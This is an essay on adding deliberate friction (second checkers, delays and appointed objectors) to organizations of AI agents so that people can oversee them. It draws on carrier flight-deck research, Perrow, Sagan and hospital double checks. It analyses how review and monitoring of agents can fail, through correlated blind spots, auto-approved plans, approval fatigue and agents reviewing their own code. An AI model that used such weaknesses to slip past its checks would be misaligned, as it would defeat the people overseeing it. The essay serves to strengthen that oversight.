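# Deliberate friction as a safety measure in organizations of AI agents

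## What friction is and how it could help people oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of such a system as a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. An agent organization is several agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

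Software teams already work this way. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that share the daily upkeep of a codebase. They sort incoming feedback, plan changes, write the code, review it and report on progress, each on its own schedule, while people set the goals and look at the output. Suppose a customer complains that a web shop charged twice for one order. One agent logs the complaint, another finds the cause, a third rewrites the payment code and a fourth reviews the change. The new code could be live before any person has seen the complaint.

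Oversight is the ability of responsible people to notice what agents do, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Someone who reads the log the next morning can notice and judge what an agent did, but is too late to stop it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

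Software teams used to get much of their oversight because code was slow to write. An experienced engineer could read a change faster than a beginner could write it, so reviewers kept up without anyone having planned it, as the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents write far faster than anyone can read, so reviewers no longer keep up. Deliberate friction would restore some of the lost slowness. It doesn't require every agent to be trustworthy, which is part of its appeal. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) states the general idea, which is to get reliable collective behaviour from the design of the institution without first perfecting each member.

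### What counts as friction

Friction is any step that someone deliberately adds to catch errors or allow intervention, and that takes time or resources. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* calls such steps "speed bumps" and describes a small test by Renée Richardson Gosline, a researcher at the business school, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture employees did a writing task with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. A medium level of friction made them scrutinize the text more without slowing them much. One writing task is very different from the work of a team of agents, but the test shows that a check can take little extra time.

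Three kinds of friction matter here. Redundancy means that more than one person or agent does or checks the same work. Delay means that an action has to wait for a set time or an approval. Structured disagreement means that some members have the role, incentive or power to object. Real procedures mix them. For example, a rule that a release must wait for approval from a second engineer, whose job is to look for reasons to withhold it, combines all three.

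Many slow steps take time and catch nothing. A fair test of a step is whether it could ever change what happens next. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for running several copies of the company's coding agent as a team, describes an approval step that fails this test. One copy leads the others, and for risky work a teammate can draw up a plan first and ask the lead to approve it. The software then approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Planning may still improve the work, and the teammate's later edits still go through the ordinary permission prompts, but the approval step itself cannot stop a bad plan. Real checks can also become useless through approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests, most of them harmless, stop paying attention.

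### Why each kind might work

Adding checkers reduces the share of errors that get through, provided that their mistakes are independent and one objection is enough to stop an action. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors, the second misses the same share of whatever got past the first, so two checkers together miss *m* × *m*, and *n* checkers miss *m* to the power *n*. If each misses 20% of errors, one checker catches 80%, two catch 96% and three catch 99.2%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion, far less often than a single protection that fails one time in a hundred.

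The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known picture of this in *Human error* (2000). A hazardous system has many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. Reason compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

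People who use the Swiss cheese model don't all draw the same lesson from it. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) questioned 85 volunteers, mostly from health-care quality work, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice. The model supports both answers, but the preference for plugging holes may make some sense, since a new slice adds little protection if its holes line up with the old ones.

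That is the weak point of the arithmetic: it depends on independence. If Dung and Mai's ten protections all fail in exactly the same cases, the chance of failure stays at one in ten and nine of them are useless. Partial overlap does a lot of damage too. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, adds a term for a common cause that defeats two barriers at once. Extended to *n* checks, with *c* for the probability of the common cause, the joint miss rate becomes

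*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

Suppose three checkers share a blind spot that makes them all miss 2% of errors, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. Together they miss 2.8% of errors. Without the blind spot, their misses would be fully independent and they would together miss 0.8%. A fourth checker lowers the rate from 2.8% to about 2.2%, but adding more checkers can't lower it below 2%.

Shared blind spots have ordinary causes. Reason describes "latent conditions", such as time pressure or understaffing, that managers and designers create long before any accident. One staffing cut can weaken every layer that relies on people. Among agents, the obvious possible cause is that the checkers are copies of the same model or of models with similar training. Measurements of language models do find correlated errors, meaning that several checkers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Engineers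 address shared blind spots by using different kinds of checks. For code, running a test is probably a better second check than a second reading. For human reviewers, Mitchell and colleagues list the low-effort measure of having them write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they don't just repeat its judgement.

Delay works differently, by giving a person time to step in before harm becomes permanent. Say that harm becomes permanent *h* minutes after an agent acts, and that a person needs *r* minutes to notice, judge and step in. Oversight succeeds only if *r* is smaller than *h*. When an agent deletes a customer database that has no backup, *h* is close to zero, and training can't make a person that quick. A rule that holds every deletion for *d* minutes changes the condition to *r* < *h* + *d*, which a person can meet if *d* is long enough. The usual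 alternative is to undo the damage afterwards, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work when agents take consequential, irreversible actions.

A delay doesn't help people oversee agents unless someone checks the agents' work during it. In some jobs, waiting is itself dangerous. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) calls for mandatory friction in high-stakes judgements, but it would prohibit artificial debate in low-stakes information retrieval and in settings with extreme time limits and no possibility of human override.

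Disagreement helps by showing a person where to look. Reading a 400-line change to find out whether anything is wrong with it takes a long time, but checking an objection that line 212 charges the card before confirming the order takes perhaps half a minute. Dung and Mai describe the same mechanism in AI debate, where two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and make the judge's job easier by exposing each other's errors. The approach assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. If that is wrong, a fluent objector can make people search for faults that don't exist. An objector with the same blind spot as the author won't object at all, and a busy person may well take that to mean the change is fine.

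### Six hundred actions an hour

Human attention limits how many agents a person can oversee. If twenty agents each take 30 consequential actions an hour, they take 600 in total. A reviewer who needs two minutes per action can check only 30 an hour, which is one agent's output, so the other 570 go unchecked or join the queue. A fixed ten-minute wait doesn't help, because the same 600 actions arrive ten minutes later.

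The company could slow the agents twentyfold, so that each takes one consequential action every 40 minutes. Every action would then get two minutes of review, but the twenty agents together would do only as much work as one did before. Anthropic reports a milder version of this, in which some teams limit how much work their agents do per day to keep the number of items for human review sustainable.

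It could hire until it has twenty reviewers. That keeps the speed but takes twenty hours of labour for every hour the agents run, with no breaks. Each reviewer also sees only a twentieth of the actions, so a fault that arises between agents, such as one misreading what another handed over, may look harmless to every reviewer. Reid and colleagues describe a version of this problem, in which the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across several agents' logs.

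Alternatively, the one reviewer could check a random sample. Thirty actions out of 600 is 5%, so even a reviewer who never makes a mistake has a 95% chance of missing a single disastrous action. Repeated faults are easier to find. If the agents make the same error ten times in an hour, the sample will include at least one instance about 40% of the time. Reid and colleagues recommend sorting by risk instead, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and people for the irreversible or unfamiliar ones. This makes much better use of the 30 reviews, provided that the sorting correctly identifies dangerous actions.

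The last option is to let machines do the checking, as many companies already do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review paid for the survey, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Machine checking slows work less than the other options, but it is also the least independent, and it leaves open who should check the reviewing agents. It may not relieve people much, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which using AI for review was not associated with less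 difficulty keeping up with the volume of proposed changes. This is a correlation, and teams that were already overwhelmed may have been the most eager to adopt the tools. Still, if machine review had solved the problem, one would expect the people using it to have less trouble keeping up.

Two minutes is also optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. In the redundancy rule's terms, their *m* was higher than they thought. Mitchell and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both suggest a way that a company can estimate *m*, which is to plant known errors in the work and count how many its reviewers find.

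### Strict and lenient checking

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve something it should have stopped (false acceptance) or stop something it should have approved (false rejection). Making a given checker stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured this tradeoff on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately chosen to include extra hard cases. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a guard held every action at or above a threshold for a person to review. The guard held up 26% of the safe actions with the threshold at 35, and 88% with the threshold at 10. To stop every dangerous action, it had to hold up nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger scoring model improved the tradeoff only modestly. A person can still release a held action, but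 each review takes time. The tradeoff is probably less severe in practice, because an ordinary working day would contain more easy cases. The results also depend on Turan's judgment alone about which actions counted as dangerous.

Adding reviewers involves the same tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms. Suppose that three independent reviewers each hold a veto, so any one of them can block an action, and that each misses 20% of errors and wrongly stops 10% of harmless actions. Together they miss only 0.8% of errors, but they stop 27% of harmless actions. If nearly all of the 600 actions are harmless, that is about 160 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy more than five human reviewers. If a majority decides instead, false rejections fall to about 3%, but misses rise to about 10%. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm a miss does. Turan weighted the worst misses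 fifty times as heavily as a false alarm, and with that weighting the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. That policy would make no sense for corrections to a help page, where a miss does little harm.

This arithmetic does not show how often real checkers miss problems, how often they miss the same ones, or how long a company will keep paying for checkers. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the cost of oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. A company that keeps its checks may also face competitors that drop theirs. Navies, hospitals, stock exchanges and software companies have tried forms of deliberate friction, and their experience helps show whether it catches the problems that matter and whether organizations keep using it.

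## Aircraft carriers and the study of high-reliability organizations

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn why some organizations run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its dangers would lead people to expect. The group called these high-reliability organizations. Its founders were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts, and Gene Rochlin, who taught energy and resources. Their most striking case was the US Navy aircraft carrier, where young crews do fast, hazardous work under many overlapping checks and nearly always get it right.

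Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, explains that the group chose to begin with three organizations that already seemed to do far better than expected: the federal air traffic control system, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson* in peacetime. It later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value early on, because both require the researcher to already know the basics of the place. So the researchers went to sea with the two carriers, under four captains, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea, watching the work and talking to the people who did it.

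Conditions on the carriers did not seem to favour safety. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that almost the entire crew changed every forty months and that half the officers left each year. No two carriers were quite alike, and much of what the crew knew about running one was not written down. One senior officer compared the job to running San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side and a staff of 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aeroplane up close.

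### How a carrier lands an aircraft

A jet landing on a carrier has too little deck to stop with its own brakes. A hook at its tail catches a steel cable, and a machine below deck, the arresting-gear engine, controls how hard the cable pulls. The crew has to set this machine for the weight and speed of each aircraft. If they set it for a heavier aircraft than the one landing, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set it for a lighter one, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

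The ship has four such engines, in separate compartments. Once the crew has identified the incoming aircraft, four teams set the engines by hand. Because the teams work apart, they should all make the same mistake only if the control tower gives them the wrong figure, and the tower has its own cross-checks. The tower and the platform of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot in, both repeat the settings. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the same communications net. Experienced listeners don't follow every word, but they react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, count at least three people with control over the setting, supervised by the air boss, the officer in charge of flight operations.

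By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the *Enterprise*. The landings required about a million separate settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members put the number of serious setting errors in the whole US fleet at perhaps six or seven in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and his co-authors estimated about one serious uncorrected error per million settings. A typical deployment involves 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so at that rate a ship would have one serious error every 25 to 33 deployments.

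It is harder to tell how much of this record the checks explain. The researchers could estimate how many setting errors got through, but the Navy did not document those that someone noticed and corrected. The teams may have chosen a wrong setting once in a thousand times, with the listeners catching nearly every case, or only once in a hundred thousand times, with the listeners contributing much less.

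Anyone on deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor, also has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing something wrong, without asking a superior. Officers may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often praise one publicly for being right. A mistaken stop usually does little harm, because the aircraft can circle and try again.

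Leveson and her co-authors point out that a junior sailor may abort a landing but not order one. Aborting is almost always safe because a carrier usually has little other traffic around it, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is going on elsewhere. Aborting can create a new danger at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off a landing and come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

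Other decisions follow the chain of command in routine operations, Roberts writes, but in emergencies and at high tempo they go to the people with the relevant expertise, whatever their rank. Officers from many units argue over the plan for the next day's flying, and each resists demands that would compromise their own unit's safety. A superior settles the matter by direct order only if the officers reach an impasse, which is rare. This structured disagreement takes place the day before the flights, when an hour of arguing does little harm.

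### Fast and redundant

On a heavy day of flying, the crew sets the arresting gear 600 to 1,000 times, which works out to 150 to 250 landings. Most of the checking happens while the aircraft is approaching, so it requires people and attention but adds hardly any time. A carrier has to feed and house around six thousand people. A lone reviewer checking 600 agent actions an hour has far more work per hour and nobody else monitoring.

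So carriers are poor evidence for slowness as such, though they don't show that it is useless. Leveson's group lists some obvious ways to cut the accident rate on carriers: land aircraft less often, fly only in perfect weather, and let only the most experienced pilots land. The Navy can't accept these limits because it has to train for combat. Air traffic control, another of the Berkeley group's cases, does accept such limits. Its controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it does harm.

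Carriers also keep some slack. In peacetime they can delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flying, without major consequences. Some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over the tasks of a unit that fails. When the Navy shortened one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. Working fast with many checks seems to require a lot of slow preparation.

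### The five principles

In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley researchers early on, published a paper with Sutcliffe and Obstfeld that reduced the findings to five principles. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarizes the paper, and *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, restates the principles for AI researchers. The principles differ considerably in how much friction they involve.

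- Preoccupation with failure. People report mistakes and near misses, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* sums up the attitude as "assume that each day will be a bad day". One sailor reported a lost tool, which grounded every aircraft, and received a commendation for it. Reporting costs little, but grounding the aircraft is a delay in the full sense.
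- Reluctance to simplify. People with different backgrounds interpret the same event, and frequent adversarial reviews test the favoured explanation. This is plainly friction, with both redundancy and structured disagreement in it.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group keeps track of the whole system and asks whether the known causes account for what it is doing. The group takes staff, so it counts as a mild form of friction, but nobody has to wait for it.
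- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise coping with surprises and improvising new procedures. This helps them recover from errors and holds nothing up.
- Underspecification of structures, which later became "deference to expertise". Decisions go to whoever knows most. Mostly this removes friction, since nobody waits for a superior. The exception is the right of any member to halt operations.

Of the five principles, only the reluctance to simplify consists entirely of friction. A company that only gave its agents more reviewers would be copying one of the five.

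### Perrow's normal accidents

The Berkeley work was partly an answer to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident, however good its managers are. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't follow. In a tightly coupled system, one event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

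In Perrow's view, adding checks doesn't solve this problem, because each check is another part that can interact with the rest, and backups tempt people to take risks. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster, for example, had a second rubber O-ring seal as a backup for the first. Decision makers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup, but when the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too. An agent organization could fail similarly if its coding agents, or the people in charge of them, relied on reviewers to catch the mistakes they let through.

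La Porte regarded the Berkeley research as a continuation of Perrow's work, but Perrow rejected that description. The political scientist Scott Sagan first cast the two as rival theories in a 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety. Weick and his colleagues, who proposed the five principles, replied that constant attention counters both of Perrow's dangers, because it helps people understand a complex system and loosens tight coupling by leading them to interrupt and redirect the process. Perrow thought that an organization had to choose between central control, which tightens coupling, and local control, which adds complexity. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how high-reliability organizations combine the two, with shared goals and culture from the centre and decisions made on the spot. The paper also reports an attempt to reconcile the theories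 by considering change over time, in which good practice holds for years but can slowly drift away from the written procedures.

Leveson's group makes a more damaging criticism of both sides. Perrow's chart of industries puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the dangerous corner, yet airliners have few accidents and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining sits fairly low on the chart but has a terrible accident history. Perrow conceded that he may have placed some industries using a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. But the Berkeley group can't claim to have refuted Perrow either, because the systems it studied were not tightly coupled; engineers had deliberately loosened them. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors that barely interact and limits what passes between them.

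This seems right. If coupling is a design choice, a company can ask how tightly coupled its agents are before it asks how many reviewers they need. Twenty agents that edit the same live system are tightly coupled, and reviewers may not have time to help. The agents would be loosely coupled if each edited a separate copy of the code that the others couldn't touch until a test had passed.

### Studying only the successes

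A second objection, about method, is that the Berkeley group chose organizations that were already doing well and described what they did. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether organizations with bad records also have buddy checks, repeated settings and sailors who may stop the work. Roberts admits that most researchers in the field still select cases by their success. In the group's defence, Bourrier notes that it never set out to test a large sample, or even to give recommendations. Industry later turned the group's descriptions into a list of conditions for success, and the term "high-reliability organization" into a marketing label.

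The carrier research contains a few comparisons from within the Navy. A ship with a shortened training period ran higher risks, and the crew of a new carrier had a great deal to learn before serious flying could begin. Both cases suggest that training and practice matter for safety, but neither isolates the effect of a second checker.

High reliability may be a property of a carrier's flight deck and not of the whole ship. The *Enterprise* had a spotless arresting-gear record, but it ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, at around the time of the study. The researchers suspected that an unusually difficult exercise was partly to blame. Navigation took place on the same ship as the arresting-gear work, but it was a different job with more formal rules. Roberts accepts the wider point that the group studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones.

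Perrow also suspected the researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied. There is some basis for this, since the 1987 article appeared in the Navy's own *Naval War College Review*, thanked the Navy as host, and warned against cutting the time that ships spend in training. But it is hard to see how anyone could have learned what a dozen people listen for without spending weeks among them. Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which are also biased because they leave out the days when nothing did.

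### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Probably the most important criticism for agent organizations is that reliability and safety are different. Leveson's group defines reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while poisoning the neighbours. Safety doesn't imply reliability either, since a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing.

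The Mars Polar Lander shows how parts that look safe can together cause an accident. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced stray signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software switched off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified. The fault lay in how they interacted, which no one had checked, so a second copy of any of them would have done the same thing.

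Checks like those on the arresting gear guard against random failures by people or machines, but do little against a design flaw. Leveson and her co-authors rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, separate the parts, or install an interlock, a device that makes the dangerous sequence impossible. For AI agents, this would mean removing their ability to delete the customer database before adding a third reviewer for deletions.

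The Berkeley side can partly answer this, because some of its principles go beyond component failure. The small group that asks whether known causes explain the system's behaviour is looking for the kind of interaction that destroyed the lander. But such a group needs to see the whole system, and a reviewer agent that receives one change at a time sees only part of it.

The studied organizations also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, and their technology changed slowly. Leveson's group counts only a few major changes in about 75 years of carrier aviation, chiefly the arrival of jets. Safety was also easy to prioritize, since a peacetime carrier exists largely to practise launching and landing aircraft without losing them. In most companies, safety competes with other goals. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver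 that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

The two camps disagree about how stable a carrier is. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts call flight operations the least stable environment they studied, because the crew turns over constantly and has to rebuild its working routines about every eighteen months. Both camps can be right, since a carrier's people change quickly while its technology changes slowly. Each new crew therefore learns a job that the previous one had mastered. A company that changes its agents' model, tools and tasks every few months has much less time to learn what normal operation looks like.

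### From flight decks to AI agents

In a 2018 note that made an early case for applying this research to AI, Dietterich argued that people and AI systems together must function as a high-reliability organization wherever errors could be catastrophic. He drew three lessons. First, AI systems should follow the five principles, for example by watching for anomalies and near misses and by combining diverse models so that no single model's error decides the outcome. Second, people should not deploy AI where the organization around it can't be highly reliable. Third, AI systems should monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence and have the power to halt operations when they find it.

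Dietterich illustrates the second lesson with face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, about ten for every correct match. Dietterich thinks that officers at such events could cope by having a person check every alarm and by looking for patterns in the false ones, but that an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. The same software would be tolerable in one organization and dangerous in the other, depending on whether anyone has time to check.

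The third lesson needs the qualification that Leveson's group attached to the sailor's veto, which is that a halt is harmless only if it leaves things in a safe state. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave both wrong. A company therefore has to design the work so that stopping is safe before it gives every agent a stop button.

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) turn the five principles into concrete proposals for coding agents but do not test them. To make agents reluctant to simplify, they would require an agent to run its code before committing a change. For sensitivity to operations, they would have several agents examine critical parts of the code, for example by debating them. For resilience, a separate agent would find and fix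 bugs. Subordinate agents could also disobey a lead agent, through negotiation, when a task is unsafe.

These proposals are sensible, though some differ from practice on a carrier, where a sailor who sees a loose tool doesn't negotiate. The oddest adaptation is of preoccupation with failure. The paper proposes giving the highest reward when the whole program runs successfully and reducing or dropping the rewards for individual steps. But a near miss also ends well, so an agent that almost deleted the wrong file and happened to recover would earn the highest reward, whereas a carrier crew would want to know how it came so close.

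Agents meet some of the conditions better than sailors do. They can repeat the same check a thousand times a day without boredom, although Xian and colleagues note that agents lose track of their context over long tasks. Software can send every message to all of them. Like the listeners on a carrier, they can work as fast as those they check. A company that copied the carrier would therefore leave most of the listening to machines and assign its people to planning, which is where the Navy has its arguments.

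Another advantage is that software can enforce roles. It can give a reviewer agent the power to block a release but not to make one, which is the same one-way authority the sailor has. However, it can't make the agent object at the right moment. People also fail to object when they should. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), a sonar operator and a flight control technician on the submarine USS *Greeneville* did not question their commander, although their job descriptions required it, and the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. Agents may be no better, because they often fail to stay consistent in an assigned role over a long exchange, according to Xian and colleagues.

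Varied experience is harder to supply. The dozen people on the net are useful because they learned what normal sounds like in different jobs and on different ships. Twelve copies of one model would probably share the same idea of normal. The Navy also replaces its crew a few people at a time, and long-serving chief petty officers pass on what the manuals leave out. When a company switches all its agents to a new model, it replaces them all at once, including the most experienced, and the new agents have only what someone has written down.

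Agents also have nothing to lose in an accident. A deck petty officer told the Berkeley researchers about being responsible for the lives of the people in the gang, and fear for those lives keeps people alert in a way that a job description doesn't. Training might produce a working substitute for that fear if it rewards agents for stopping when in doubt. The Navy's practice of not punishing sailors for a needless halt carries over rather well. Developers who penalize an agent for every false alarm should expect it to stop raising alarms, as punished sailors would.

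Organizations of AI agents could be either worse or better than human ones at remembering near misses. An agent that starts each task afresh remembers none, but agents can also share a long-term memory, for which Xian and colleagues find no exact equivalent in human organizations. All the agents could then learn of one agent's near miss by the next day. Someone has to record it first, however, and even the Navy kept no record of the wrong settings that its crews caught in time.

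## Second checkers and appointed critics among people

Scott Sagan, who cast Perrow and the Berkeley group as rivals, tested both theories on the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He collected cases in which layers of backup in the forces' warning and communication systems failed together or made matters worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. The paper describes three ways this can happen, all of which apply to second checkers in general.

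### How backups backfire

One danger is that a single fault can disable every backup at once. A list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which follows Sagan's book where accounts differ, includes a clear example. On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, lost every link to NORAD, the command that watched for an attack. It also lost contact with the three radar stations used to detect Soviet missiles. The links supposedly took independent routes, so it seemed that either they had all failed by coincidence or the Soviet Union had attacked. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. In fact, all the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

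Adding a backup can create a fault that disables both the backup and the original system. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber was flying near the radar station at Thule, Greenland, partly to serve as the station's spare radio relay. The plane caught fire, the crew bailed out, and it crashed seven miles offshore with nuclear weapons on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but the weapons' design at the time couldn't rule one out. A nuclear explosion would have cut both the direct radio link and the relay and set off the automatic bomb alarm, just as a Soviet attack would have.

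Sagan illustrates the problem with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. Suppose that 40% of engine failures are violent enough, for example because of a fire, to destroy all the other engines too. If each engine fails on a share *q* of flights, an aircraft with *n* engines loses all of them with probability

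1 − (1 − 0.4*q*)ⁿ + (0.6*q*)ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance of at least one violent failure, and the last gives the chance that every engine fails quietly. If *q* is 1%, which is far too high for a real engine but keeps the arithmetic easy, one engine gives a 1% chance of disaster, two give 0.8% and three give 1.2%. Three engines are therefore more dangerous than one. A shared blind spot only limits how much extra checkers can help, whereas each extra engine adds its own chance of destroying the others. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

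People also put in less effort when they know somebody else is checking. Sagan calls this social shirking, and psychologists call it social loafing. Engineers can ignore the effect when they add engines, but it matters for guards and inspectors, who know about each other. Sagan worked through a case in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. According to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, a crew of two or three in this case is still more reliable than one person, but reliability falls as the crew grows larger and eventually drops below that of a lone operator.

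A false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis may be an example. On 28 October 1962, a newly opened radar site at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the warning came from the more trusted station at Moorestown, New Jersey, and the operators there didn't correct the error. They may have left the matter to others. They may also have been confused, since that morning they had mistaken a test tape and a passing satellite for a nuclear attack.

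Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that reviewers shirked before the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than a hundred of them had apparently missed switches that were upside down. Norman concludes that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the fault. This conclusion seems too strong, because even a hundred diligent reviewers would have missed the fault if they had all relied on the same wrong assumption.

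Finally, people may use added safety as a reason to take more risks, which is how Sagan interprets the *Challenger* launch. The four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal.

This reading is contested. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and engineering culture had gradually made such risks look normal. Sagan objects that the managers openly discussed the cold that night, as the rules required, and that Vaughan doesn't explain why nobody demanded more time. But the three explanations are compatible, since managers under pressure to launch would probably have welcomed a reason to think it was safe.

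Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, tried to settle the matter with a computer simulation of a site that keeps hiring guards. Security rose at first, then fell because each added guard was another possible infiltrator. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, while overconfidence didn't backfire by itself. The fall in security partly follows from the simulation's assumption that infiltration becomes easier as the guard force outgrows its supervisors. The simulation also can't show how much real people slacken, or how often a second person catches what the first one missed.

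### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades. Before a patient receives a high-risk drug, two nurses commonly have to verify the patient, the drug and the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, points out that this rule covers different kinds of check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks whether 5 millilitres looks right. Both leave the same two signatures on the chart, so researchers who watch nurses at work, as Westbrook and co-authors did on children's wards in a 2021 study, need to distinguish between them.

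The measured benefit of double-checking is small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught 80% of the first one's errors, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. In intensive care, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but it cites a systematic review that judged the evidence insufficient. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the nurses checked independently.

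So the figures may reflect the checks people carry out more than the checks the rules describe. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The step they completed most often was checking the dose, which 48% did.

Carrying out the step isn't always enough either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses or doctors had made before the double check began, none of which the check stopped. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the step that contained the error and didn't notice it. Better compliance might fix the other 15, where the nurses seem to have skipped steps, but these 14 need a different remedy.

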